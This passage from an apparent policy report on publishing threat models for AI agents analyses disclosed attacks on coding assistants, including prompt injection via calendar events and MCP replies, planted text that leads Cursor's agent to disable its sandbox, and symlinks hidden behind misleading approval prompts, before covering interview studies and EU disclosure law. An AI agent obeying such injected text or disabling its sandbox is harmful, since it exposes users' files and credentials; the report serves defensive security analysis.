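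Anthropic's answer also has a gap. The spokesperson advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software, and Anthropic had given Claude Code users similar advice in 2025. This helps against a malicious server, but in LayerX's demonstration the calendar service was legitimate and the harmful text came from whoever wrote the event. A user could sensibly trust the calendar and the command tool separately without realising that one could trigger the other, which is Mavaddat's point about combining secure components. Anthropic had not changed the product when LayerX published on February 9.

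Ten days later, Cato Networks reported two flaws, which it calls DuneSlide, in Cursor. Cursor ran commands in a sandbox without asking the user each time. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) explains that text planted in an MCP server's reply or a web search result could get the agent to disable the sandbox, after which an attacker could run anything on the computer.

Cursor rejected both reports after four days. According to Ravia, Cursor said its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, even standard ones such as the official connection to Linear, a work-tracking app. Ravia cites no public document in which Cursor had stated this exclusion. Cato then appealed to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on April 2, and they later received severity scores of 9.8 out of 10.

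In its first answer, Cursor confused the route of the attack with the defence that failed. Cursor may reasonably decline to vouch for every MCP server, but it was responsible for its own sandbox, and a web page could have delivered the same text. The reversal also shows that people inside one company can interpret its threat model differently, at least when they apply it to a case nobody foresaw.

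### TrustFall and consent to a folder

When someone opens a new folder in Claude Code, they see a prompt to confirm that they trust it. The folder can contain configuration files that list MCP servers for Claude Code to start. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, shows that these servers can start as soon as the user accepts the prompt, before Claude has done anything. The servers run outside any sandbox and can read passwords and keys anywhere in the user's files.

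Anthropic declined the report, holding that the trust prompt is the security boundary for all of a project's configuration and that a user who accepts it has consented to everything the configuration does. This rule predated the report. In October 2025, Anthropic had patched a flaw that let such servers start before the prompt appeared, and a careful outsider could have inferred the rule from that patch. The position is also practical, because programmers share project settings to save each other work, and if a tool asked for approval of every setting, they would soon learn to click without reading.

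Adversa accepts Anthropic's boundary but argues that users don't know what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt warned that the configuration could run code and offered to open the folder with MCP servers switched off. The newer prompt asks whether this is a project "you created or one you trust" and adds that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". The word "execute" gives some warning, but "here" suggests that access is limited to the project folder, when the servers can reach well beyond it.

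Some rival products had clearer prompts than Claude Code. In all four command-line coding agents that Adversa tested, accepting the prompt was the default and let the agent start a project's MCP servers. Google's Gemini CLI listed the servers by name first. Cursor's CLI warned about MCP servers without listing them, and GitHub's Copilot CLI was as vague as Claude Code.

Adversa also thinks Anthropic is inconsistent. If a project's settings would switch off Claude's permission checks, the user sees a separate red warning that defaults to refusal, but no such warning appears before unknown servers start. Anthropic answered that the two settings operate on different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence. This is a coherent explanation of the design, but it gives the user no more information.

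Anthropic's argument is weakest for automated pipelines, in which Claude Code checks proposed changes unattended. The trust prompt never appears there, so nobody can consent through it. Whoever set up the pipeline may not know that a stranger's proposed change can start a program on the company's machine, which would weaken any argument from Anthropic that this person consented. Adversa reported no fix.

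### GhostApproval and six developers

A symbolic link is a file name that points to another file elsewhere on the computer. Attackers have abused such links for decades. In Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on July 8, 2026, six coding assistants followed links out of the project folder. An assistant would appear to edit a harmless settings file while it changed a sensitive one, such as the list of keys accepted for logging in to the computer. The attack required a user to open a malicious project and ask the assistant to set it up.

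The finding also involved misleading prompts. Claude Code's model wrote in its reasoning that the settings file was really something else, but the user saw only a prompt about editing the settings file. Wiz sent its findings to all six developers between February and March and got very different answers.

| Product | What the user could do | Reported | Position on July 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity | Approve an edit under the link's name | February 26 | Fixed on May 22 |
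| Cursor | Approve an edit under the link's name | February 27 | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Amazon Q Developer | Undo the edit afterwards | March 5 | Fixed on May 27 |
| Augment | Nothing | February 12 and 14 | Acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Windsurf | Accept or reject the edit after it had happened | March 2 | Acknowledged on June 23, no fix announced |
| Claude Code | Approve an edit under the link's name | February 14 | Called out of scope on February 15, but newer versions warn the user |

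By Wiz's own count, only three of the six developers had fixed the flaw, although Wiz writes that the majority chose to. Amazon Q Developer, Augment and Windsurf changed the file before the user had approved anything, so their makers could not have argued that the user consented. Antigravity, Cursor and Claude Code asked for approval first, but the prompt was misleading. Two of their developers treated this as a vulnerability and one did not, which is much less agreement than Wiz suggests.

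The Cursor fix is also only partly independent evidence. Wiz and Ravia both identify the link flaw in Cursor as CVE-2026-50549, so one repair seems to have settled part of both disputes. Cursor's security team had already reopened Cato's report about links when Wiz reported the flaw.

Anthropic argued that the user had consented twice, once by trusting the folder and again by approving the edit. Wiz, which sells a product that detects this attack, calls that position coherent but replies that consent requires accurate information, and that a user who sees the wrong file name can't make a real decision. Wiz has the stronger argument. The TrustFall prompt described the user's choice vaguely, but the GhostApproval prompt named a file other than the one that would change, so careful reading would not have helped.

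Anthropic's documentation also supported Wiz's position. In October 2025, Anthropic's *How we approach security* said that Claude Code could not modify files in parent directories "without explicit permission", and called the limit on writing "a clear security boundary". Anthropic still used this wording in June 2026. The dispute therefore depended on whether approving a change to one file counts as explicit permission to change another, and few readers of that page would think it does.

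It is unclear when Claude Code began to warn about links. Wiz found the warning in version 2.1.173 and later. On July 7, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning came from an internal review and had been in place since version 2.1.32, released on February 5, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The first warning may have missed some cases, or one of the two accounts may be mistaken.

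If Anthropic's dates are right, its engineers had already decided that misleading prompts were worth correcting by the time a reviewer called Wiz's report out of scope. The two decisions are consistent if the warning was what Microsoft calls defence in depth, which a company may improve without promising to fix it. But then users needed to know that the limit on writing was a firm boundary only if nobody disguised the file.

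### NCC Group's line between design and flaw

Researchers have had to work out for themselves which attacks the developers of coding agents consider flaws. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, a white paper for the security company NCC Group, Plaskett (2026) examines Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex as of May 2026. Plaskett found it difficult to tell which attacks were possible "by design" and which crossed a boundary that the developer would defend. Coding agents are built to run commands, so the fact that one ran a command is little evidence of a flaw. Mitchell (2026) writes in *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* that an action that is normal inside a trusted project may be a serious issue if it happens before the user has trusted the project.

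Plaskett therefore divides attacks by whether they happen before or after the user accepts the project folder. Code that runs before acceptance counts as a vulnerability. For example, an early 2.1 version of Claude Code for Windows could run a program planted in a downloaded project before showing the trust prompt, a flaw Anthropic fixed. After acceptance, the user is responsible for risks from the project's configuration and for the security of the computer the agent runs on. The developer is still responsible for protecting files outside the project and for making the sandbox and network restrictions work. Developers have also fixed many flaws that let an agent act without asking for required approval. If a user deliberately chooses a mode that skips all permission checks, the resulting danger counts as intended behaviour because the developers have documented it.

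Applying this division to the five disputes makes the developer responsible for DuneSlide and GhostApproval, since both let an agent change files outside the project without meaningful approval. It leaves the user mostly responsible for TrustFall, although Plaskett concedes that the settings in a downloaded project endanger people who don't review them. The user is probably also responsible for the Cursor flaw on the Mac, because the attack starts from malware on the user's computer. Plaskett leaves out MCP servers, whose risks he considers well known, so the paper offers little guidance on Claude Desktop Extensions.

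The division matches the developers' decisions fairly well, but it can't independently show whether those decisions were right, because Plaskett derived the categories for trusted folders largely from flaws that developers had already agreed to fix. The categories describe current practice, which can be too lenient. Practice also differs between products in ways that a user could easily miss. For instance, the desktop version of Cursor turns the trust prompt off by default, so a rule about what happens "before the user accepts" doesn't apply under the default settings.

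Rules for reporting flaws fill part of this gap. In a passage on Claude Code, Plaskett quotes what appears to be a category from a developer's reporting rules, covering permission prompts that display "different information than what will actually be executed". If Anthropic's rules already included this category in February, its reviewer should probably have accepted Wiz's report. Outsiders may be able to check, because HackerOne, where Anthropic takes reports, keeps dated versions of the company's policies. Those versions are more useful in a dispute than a documentation page without a version number.

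### What a dated public threat model would have changed

Publishing a threat model would have helped least with the flaws themselves. A developer who has overlooked a weakness will leave it out of the threat model, published or not. GhostApproval is a partial exception, because the same weakness existed in six products. If Anthropic had recognised the danger of disguised links by February 5 and described it in a public threat model, the makers of the other five could have tested for it then, more than three months before Google and Amazon released their fixes. Plaskett observes that flaws in one coding agent often turn up in another because their designs are similar, so this benefit could recur. But the threat model would also have alerted attackers, and at least two of the products still had no announced fix in July. A developer in this position should warn its competitors privately first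 and publish once they have had time to respond.

Published threat models would have changed the arguments more. In the Mac case, Shostack + Associates notes that if a published threat model had not mentioned local attackers, outsiders could have asked whether Cursor's answer reflected hindsight, an oversight or haste. In GhostApproval, one sentence on whether approval covers the file shown or the file changed would have settled the dispute, probably against Anthropic. A developer would find it hard to publish a rule that users consent to changes they can't see. Having to publish an exclusion is a useful test of whether it is reasonable.

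Publishing a threat model would have helped little with DuneSlide and could even have done harm. A precise one would have distinguished a malicious MCP server from an honest one that passes on a stranger's text, and Cursor's first reviewer might then have accepted the reports. But Cato appealed quickly, so the rejection caused a delay of only three days. If Cursor had published a blanket exclusion of MCP misuse, a less persistent researcher might have read it and never reported the flaws. Developers can reduce this danger by promising that specific things won't happen, such as a command escaping the sandbox, and accepting reports of any such failure, however the attacker causes it.

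A published threat model would have helped buyers most with Claude Desktop Extensions. Anthropic could have warned them that text from any connected service can trigger any tool they have allowed to run without asking. A company that knew this could leave confirmation switched on for tools that run commands, or keep those tools off computers where Claude also reads calendar invitations from outsiders. The warning would have given attackers little help, since LayerX's attack worked without hidden text or special wording. A warning about the Mac flaw in Cursor would have mattered to fewer buyers, because hardly anyone chooses a code editor by whether other programs can use its permissions. Still, a company that relies on Mac permissions could have denied Cursor access to sensitive folders.

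TrustFall shows that a published threat model can help the companies that buy an agent product more than the programmers who use it. A company that learned from a threat model that automated pipelines never show the trust prompt could keep Claude Code away from changes proposed by strangers, or run it on machines that hold no valuable passwords. A programmer who has just downloaded a project and wants to start work will not stop to read one, and needs the information in the prompt itself, as in Gemini CLI's list of the servers about to start.

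## Interview studies of how threat models are made and used

A public threat model can settle a dispute or inform a buyer only if it is accurate, up to date and clear to outsiders. Most companies keep their threat models private, so the best evidence about the quality of these documents comes from interviews with the people who write them, along with a few field studies and experiments. Hardly any of this research concerns AI agents, and most of the people interviewed already thought threat modelling was worthwhile.

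### What teams write down

Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations, in sectors such as finance, transport and energy, for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024). The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the study and supplied the contacts. The researchers gave no percentages because the sample was small. No interviewee came from an organisation that had tried threat modelling and given it up.

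In a typical session, a facilitator from the security team explains the method to the developers, an architect and the product owner. The group draws a diagram of the system, often a data-flow diagram, and uses STRIDE loosely to prompt ideas. The group usually stops when nobody can think of another threat or when it has covered every part of the diagram. The session generally produces a report with the diagram, the threats, the existing defences and recommendations.

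That is close to what a published threat model should contain, but the organisations tried to keep the writing short. One participant doubted that writing it up was always worth the effort, and some teams gave a presentation to save time. Readers who did not attend the session may struggle to understand the slides.

In *Threat modeling: from infancy to maturity*, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020) examined 20 threat modelling projects that Toreon, a Belgian consultancy, carried out for nine customers. Toreon's experts spent an average of about 69 hours on each project, though this varied widely. In one 45-hour project, they spent 21 hours on meetings and 24 on analysing the results, preparing the review and checking the report. The later work was important because people in the meetings sometimes overlooked parts of the system or recorded a colleague's point wrongly. A developer who publishes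 a threat model straight after the meetings risks including those mistakes.

### Gaps in the analysis

In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) studied 12 experts in medical device security. Regulators require threat models for many such devices, so these experts should have more practice than most. The experts would not share their companies' designs or discuss real threat models, for fear of revealing intellectual property. The researchers therefore made up three fictional devices, an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer, and asked each expert to think aloud about two of them for up to 30 minutes each.

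The experts seldom worked through a diagram in order. In 11 of the 24 reviews, they mixed several approaches or followed none that the researchers could identify. In six, they followed a use case from start to finish, such as a surgeon operating through the robot. Following a use case can reveal problems that arise between components, which are common in agents that connect a calendar to a tool for running commands. None of the experts checked the finished threat model for gaps, though they might have done so at work, where they have colleagues, tools and more time. The researchers did not score the quality of the results.

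The experts also tended to name defences without naming the threats. All 12 suggested controls on what users may do, but only five mentioned elevation of privilege, the threat that such controls address. Another expert can infer the missing threat, but a buyer may not be able to. If a threat model states only that an email agent asks before sending, the reader can't tell whether the developer was worried about the user's own mistakes or about instructions from strangers. The developer should match every defence to a threat before publishing.

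Methods made for AI systems also have gaps. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to a company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, nine of which were relevant.

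| Risk on OWASP's list | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Poisoned data or models | Found | Found | Found |
| Excessive use of computing resources | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply-chain weaknesses | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | Missed | Missed | Missed |
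| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Leaked system instructions | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Excessive agency means giving a model more freedom to act than is safe, a central concern for any agent that can send mail. The study covered only one system, and the researchers left a risk unmatched when the match was unclear, so they may have undercounted the matches. Even so, a developer could follow one of these methods carefully and publish a threat model that looks complete but omits a major risk. An outsider with OWASP's list could notice the omission, which is an argument for letting outsiders read the threat model.

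AI assistance might reduce the effort of the analysis, but the evidence so far is limited. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling. More capable models may have fewer problems with this task. Noticing that a threat is missing is a different skill from sorting threats, and it matters more for a published document.

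Researchers who build threat-modelling tools need finished threat models to test them on. *AegisShield* (2025), which presents one such tool that uses AI, drew its data from 15 published case studies. If developers published more threat models, researchers would have more realistic tests.

### How often teams update them

Participants in the Dutch study overwhelmingly agreed that threat modelling should be continuous, but their organisations mostly did it once and rarely returned to the result. Security teams were still working through a backlog of high-risk applications already in use. One participant complained that the documentation they received was "almost never up-to-date", so the group had to start each session by correcting the drawing. None of the organisations had software that triggered a review when the code changed.

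Yskout and colleagues report that repeating the entire process is often the only practical way to revise a threat model, and that good records of earlier assumptions make this more efficient. At Toreon's average of 69 hours, three full repeats a year would take 207 hours, or more than five working weeks for one expert. The developer of an email agent could reduce that time by recording what each entry depends on. If the entry on leaked attachments assumes that the agent can't create calendar invitations, the team knows to revisit that entry when it adds the feature.

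The Dutch organisations are not typical of agent developers, since software is not their main business. But a young company that releases a new version every few weeks has even more changes to keep up with. Colleagues misled by an outdated private threat model can ask whoever wrote it, but buyers who rely on an outdated public one usually can't. A developer that won't maintain a public threat model should therefore at least state which product version it describes.

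### The exercise and the record

Several Dutch participants thought, like Mavaddat, that most of the value lies in the process. The best measurements of what threat modeling can achieve come from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) describes training 25 of the command's staff in a method called Center of Gravity. Participants identify the one asset their work most depends on, list what it needs to function, and work out who or what could take those things away. Each person attended a one-hour class and a one-hour individual session. They took about 37 minutes on average to produce a plan.

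Together they proposed 147 measures. By their own assessment, 33% were new, 31% would improve existing defences and the rest were already in place. After 30 days, 20 of the 25 reported using ideas from the training in their daily work. The organisation also acted on the plans, with measurable results over 120 days:

- It installed 1,331 new sensors on computers it had not been monitoring, which led to the discovery of 541 intrusion attempts.
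- It required a second login step for 80 accounts, which stopped attackers from taking over five privileged ones.
- It ran a 24-hour bug bounty trial, in which outsiders found three unknown flaws in a public web server.

These are impressive results for two hours of training per person, but the study had no control group. Most of the measures were standard security advice, and staff might have proposed them after any exercise that gave them time to think about the city's weaknesses. These benefits didn't depend on anyone outside the organisation reading the plans, so the results support writing threat models but not publishing them.

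The written plans were weaker than the results. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they identified, but that nine were not detailed enough to carry out. One analyst's entire plan was to set up and test a backup system and improve how changes were controlled and undone. Such notes may be enough for the person who wrote them, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from them.

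But written records are also useful. Dutch participants found that a threat model made penetration tests simpler because the testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, knew better what to examine. In New York, staff posted urgent tasks from their plans on a meeting-room wall, which helped them follow up. The Dutch organisations often had no such system, and whether anyone acted on a threat depended on the team's other priorities.

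The New York study was also carefully redacted. Stevens and colleagues described the kinds of defences the city had added and what those defences achieved. They left out product names and the details of specific threats, but readers can still learn from the study. An agent developer publishing a threat model has a harder task, because it would also have to describe risks that remain.

Publishing threat models could affect what people are willing to write in them. One Dutch participant warned that once threat modelling becomes a compliance requirement, teams "will just not write stuff down anymore". The participant was talking about internal mandates, but a team that expects customers and lawyers to read its notes could react the same way. Publishing a separate, edited version would reduce this risk.

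### Whether outsiders can use them

Most of the Dutch participants said threat models were hard to interpret, even inside the organisation. Teams could read the same model differently, partly because they had no shared conventions for diagrams. One participant was more worried about teams assuming that somebody else would deal with a threat. A buyer could easily make the same assumption about an agent's developer, so a public threat model should name who is responsible for each defence.

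Buyers with security staff have a use for this information. When the Dutch organisations bought software, they depended on what the supplier was willing to tell them, and some suppliers provided much less detailed security documentation than others. In one case, participants said that threat modelling during a purchase later prevented a ransomware attack.

Experiments suggest that readers can benefit from parts of a threat model. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (2024), participants analysed an application's security significantly more accurately when they had a data-flow diagram. Links from the diagram to the source code also helped them give correct evidence for their answers, though a developer with closed code can't offer such links. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mbaka and colleagues in which written descriptions were sometimes more useful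 than diagrams for judging whether an analysis was complete. A developer should therefore publish both diagrams and written descriptions.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also gave their results to seven developers of the email-processing system. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and thought the team would have missed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. So a written report can teach people about a product they know well, but a buyer would start out knowing much less.

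*An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (2025) offers some evidence about who asks for public security documents. It examined 711 requests and comments about the files in which projects explain how to report a flaw. About 80% asked a project to add such a file, and 12% asked for revisions. Nearly half of the requests to add a file came from a single bug-bounty platform. People who look for flaws evidently want these files, but buyers seldom post on a project's issue tracker, so the study provides little information about them.

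Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest comparing public threat models with privacy labels, the short summaries of data collection that appear in app stores. Apple introduced its labels in December 2020 and relies on developers to fill them in. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) watched 12 developers do this for their own apps and found that misunderstandings were common. In *Lalaine*, Xiao and colleagues (2023) compared the labels of 5,102 apps with the apps' actual behaviour and found many mismatches. In *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users, who found the labels' structure confusing and some of the terms unfamiliar.

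The findings about the accuracy of labels probably apply to threat models too, because developers write both about their own products, usually without an independent check. A threat model is also longer and less standardised than a label, which leaves more room for error. The findings about readers are less relevant to a large company, whose security staff may spend days assessing an agent before buying it, than to a shop owner who wants help with email and has nobody to explain terms like "residual risk".

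None of these studies gave buyers a public threat model and measured what they did with it. When Kohnfelder and Shostack wrote their paper in 2025, they knew of no earlier formal work on publishing threat models at all. An experiment could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Researchers could ask people who buy software for companies to choose between two email agents, one of which can send calendar invitations to strangers without asking. Half of the buyers would get both products' threat models, and the other half only the ordinary documentation. If the threat models raised the share who chose the safer agent from 50% to 70%, the number of buyers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would be roughly

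$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.7\times0.3)}{(0.7-0.5)^2}\approx 90$$

The researchers should also ask the buyers which permissions they would switch off, and whether they think the developer has guaranteed that the defences will work. If the threat models made no difference to the buyers' choices or settings, the case for publishing them would depend mainly on how useful they are to integrators and security researchers.

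## Disclosure to regulators, auditors and customers

A developer that keeps its threat model private may still have to show it to others. From December 2027, European law will require many software makers to document much of what a threat model contains, and US regulators already receive threat models for medical devices. The public won't see most of these documents.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

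The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Under Article 13(3), a manufacturer must assess the cybersecurity risks of its product, document the assessment and update it throughout the product's support period. The assessment must cover the product's purpose, its foreseeable uses, and conditions such as the operating environment and the assets to protect. It must also state which of the Act's security requirements apply and how the manufacturer meets them.

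Article 13(4) requires the product's technical documentation to include this assessment and a justification for any requirement that doesn't apply. Annex VII also requires, among other things, a description of how the software components fit together and reports of security tests. A manufacturer that produces this documentation will have answered most of Shostack's four questions. It must keep the documentation available to the authorities for at least ten years and hand it over when they make a reasoned request.

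Annex II describes the separate information that users receive. Its point 5 requires the manufacturer to tell them of "any known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, in normal use or foreseeable misuse. The developer of an email agent would presumably have to warn users that a stranger's message could make the agent leak their mail. Point 5 doesn't require the developer to explain its defences or how often they fail.

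| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Authorities on request, and an outside assessor if the product needs one |
| Description of the architecture | The same |
| Test reports | The same |
| Circumstances that may lead to significant risks | Users |
| Instructions for secure use | Users |
| What integrators need to meet their own duties under the Act | Companies that build the product into another one |
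| List of software components | Authorities on request, and users only if the manufacturer chooses |

The Act came into force in December 2024 but applies in stages. Since September 11, 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced, manufacturers have had to report certain security problems, including vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The rules on risk assessments and user information apply from December 11, 2027. A product already on the market by then has to meet them only if its maker later modifies it substantially. Giving an agent a new tool in 2028 could well count as a substantial modification. A manufacturer that fails to meet its duties under Article 13 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

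### Which agents the Act covers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software that people download and install, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), so it should apply to coding agents and desktop assistants sold in the EU. A standalone online service is not a product under the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of newer official guidance, makes the same distinction.

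Many agents combine an installed app with the manufacturer's own servers. If the app needs those servers to perform one of its functions, the Act treats them as part of the product. An email agent on a phone would therefore fall under the Act together with the servers that run its model. The same agent might fall outside the Act if people could use it only through a website, although it would be just as vulnerable to prompt injection.

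Agents that rely on another company's model are harder to classify under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so the model that chooses the agent's actions could legally fall outside the product. The developer would presumably still have to consider the model in its risk assessment, since a hijacked model endangers the user's data wherever it runs. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* introduces non-binding guidance from July 2026 that addresses remote processing with practical examples.

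Open-source software is generally exempt from the manufacturer's duties if its makers don't earn money from it. Organisations that support such software for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a documented cybersecurity policy.

The EU's AI Act adds little for most agents. Its Article 15 sets cybersecurity requirements only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy Article 15 by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and demonstrating this in its declaration of conformity. The developer can then keep one set of technical documentation for both laws, which is still intended for the authorities.

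### Whether the Act requires publication

Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that Article 13(4) is "tantamount to requiring" a public threat model because a threat model is an essential part of a risk assessment. Shostack was more cautious on the Shostack + Associates blog, where he wrote that the Act "seems to require" publication. He also cited the architecture description in Annex VII. He expected lawyers to disagree and to use the annex's words "as applicable" and "necessary" to find ways to comply without publishing.

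The Act specifies who receives the technical documentation, and the public is not included. Authorities must protect trade secrets, and outside assessors must observe professional secrecy. Even the list of software components, which Shostack offers as a precedent for openness, goes to users only if the manufacturer decides to share it.

Article 32(5) of the EU Cyber Resilience Act is the clearest evidence that Article 13 does not require every maker to publish its technical documentation. The Act classes some products as important, including browsers, password managers and operating systems, and many of their makers will need an outside assessor. Makers of open-source products in these categories may assess themselves instead if they publish the technical documentation. This condition would be pointless if Article 13 already required everyone to publish. The maker of an open-source browser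 with a built-in agent might still publish its documentation, including its risk assessment, to avoid paying an assessor.

Point 5 of Annex II, which Kohnfelder and Shostack also quote, supports their argument better. It will force developers to tell users about some risks they might prefer not to disclose. But a list of warnings contains much less than a threat model, and it only has to accompany the product. The Act requires manufacturers to state at the time of purchase when support will end, but sets no such timing for the warnings, so a buyer might read them only after choosing a product.

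They also predict that the Act will make the work of preparing a threat model for publication more of a requirement, which would leave fewer arguments against publishing. This is plausible, since developers will have to write and maintain the underlying analysis anyway. But the analysis may not be easy to publish if developers write it mainly to satisfy an inspector.

### Medical devices and industrial equipment

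US medical device makers already give threat models to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they seek approval. Kohnfelder and Shostack report that the FDA recommends including views of the whole system and of how people will use it securely. FDA reviewers see this material before the device goes on sale, whereas a European authority may never ask for an email agent's documentation. Kohnfelder and Shostack expect device makers to be among the first to publish threat models because they have already done most of the work. But the device experts whom Thompson and colleagues studied wouldn't discuss their real threat models even with researchers.

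Kohnfelder and Shostack also cite Australian guidance that asks for a "full and detailed threat model" as a procurement requirement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) publishes this guidance, but the US agency CISA wrote it, with contributions from Australia and ten other government bodies. The guidance, *Secure by Demand* (CISA, 2025), advises operators of industrial control systems, such as those in power stations, on choosing products, and lists a threat model as one of twelve things to look for. The advice isn't binding, doesn't cover AI agents, and would allow a manufacturer to show its threat model only to customers.

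CISA's questions would nevertheless suit buyers of agents. It wants buyers to ask which attacks the manufacturer considered, what it did about them, how it plans to close the gaps in its threat model, and which other protections it assumes are in place. A company buying an email agent could learn from the last answer that the developer expects the company's own mail filter to remove most malicious messages. CISA also tells buyers to avoid products that depend entirely on attackers never reaching the network, and an agent that is safe only if nobody sends it a malicious email has the same weakness.

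Such questions work best for buyers with bargaining power. An electricity company can refuse to sign a contract until it gets an answer, but a shop owner who pays a few dollars a month for an email assistant probably won't get one.

### Confidentiality agreements and outside auditors

A developer can show its threat model to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Kohnfelder and Shostack point out that a threat model shared this way lacks the assurance that comes from wide review. A customer who finds a mistake can tell the developer, but the agreement may prevent the customer from warning anyone else.

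Developers can also hire an auditor. In a SOC 2 report, for example, an accounting firm assesses a service company's controls, and the company usually shares the result in confidence. Unlike readers of a public document, an auditor can examine internal records and check whether the safeguards exist. But the developer pays for the audit and helps decide what it covers, so auditors have some of the same incentives as the laboratories that certify products under Common Criteria. A favourable report could cover how staff manage passwords but not whether an agent can forward mail without asking.

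### Public and private disclosure compared

| | Public | Under a confidentiality agreement | To a regulator | To an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can check the claims** | Anyone, mostly by testing the product | Customers who sign | Officials with access to internal records | The auditor, within the agreed scope |
| **Cost to a small buyer** | Time to read it | Legal work and time to read it | None, but the buyer doesn't see it | Low if the developer shares the report |
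| **Likely frankness** | Lowest | Higher | High on facts, cautious about admitting breaches | High if staff trust the auditor |
| **Attacker uplift** | Highest | Low until someone leaks it | Low | Low |

Regulators have the strongest powers to check a threat model. Under European Union rules, they can demand internal documents about a product's design and testing, and fine a company up to €5 million or 1% of its turnover for a misleading answer. They can also inspect a whole category of products at once and buy samples under a false identity. But they have many products to supervise, and email agents aren't on the EU's list of important products, so the developer of one could assess it without any outsider reading its documents. Researchers and competitors have more reason to examine a threat model, but less access to it. Private disclosure doesn't help the people who report flaws. If Cursor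 had disclosed its exclusion of MCP misuse only to a regulator, the researchers at Cato Networks still wouldn't have known about it.

For small buyers, the main problem with confidentiality agreements is the cost of signing them. Suppose a company is comparing five email agents, and each agreement takes two hours of a lawyer's time at $200 an hour. The company spends $2,000 before it can read any of the threat models. That is 50 cents per employee for a company of 4,000 people, but $500 per employee for a shop with four. The shop will probably choose an agent without reading them.

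Private documents are probably franker because their authors don't have to worry about competitors or the press, but regulators can also make authors cautious. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, where applicable, to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". It isn't clear whether an authority would count an agent's remaining weakness to prompt injection as such a vulnerability. If it did, a developer that described the weakness candidly in its risk assessment could be admitting a breach. Omitting it would be no safer, because the developer could be fined for giving incomplete information.

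Private disclosure gives attackers less help, but a document with many readers is unlikely to stay secret. If each of 2,000 customers had only a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be

$$1-(1-0.001)^{2000}\approx 0.86$$

An attacker could also pose as a customer and sign the confidentiality agreement, so a developer should keep alert thresholds and similar secrets out of any version it gives to customers in general. Without those secrets in the document, the developer has much less reason to insist that customers keep the rest confidential. Regulators and auditors are few enough that a developer can reasonably show them everything.

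### A private full version with a public summary

The best argument for combining a detailed internal threat model with a short public one is that engineers and buyers need different documents. Engineers need one place to record failed tests, alert thresholds, component versions and postponed fixes. If they had to publish all of it, they would either help attackers or stop writing things down. Buyers need to know what the agent can do without asking, which threats the developer has excluded and which risks remain, and a few pages can cover this.

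Developers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act will have to maintain a file for the authorities and information for users anyway, which is similar to keeping a full threat model and a public summary. An auditor could check the summary against the full version, much as certification bodies check sanitised security targets. A developer can reduce the risk of the two versions becoming inconsistent by keeping a single document, marking each detail as public or private, and producing the summary from it.

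The weakness of the arrangement is that the developer chooses what goes in the summary and could make it too vague to use. The developer should be free to withhold a detail only if customers don't need it to protect themselves and it would help attackers. It should not leave out an entire threat, an exclusion, a residual risk or an assumption that customers have to meet.

A summary that follows this rule would be a public threat model. Kohnfelder and Shostack would probably accept it, since they recommend publishing a less detailed summary when the internal threat model is large. They would then disagree with a cautious developer only about individual details.

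Unfixed weaknesses are the hardest details to classify. In justified cases, the Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers delay publishing information about a fixed vulnerability until users have had a chance to install the update. A developer could similarly keep a newly discovered weakness in the private version while it prepares a fix. But prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so that delay could last forever. The developer should warn customers at once about what an attacker could make the agent do, and keep only the working attacks private.

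## A worked example for an email agent

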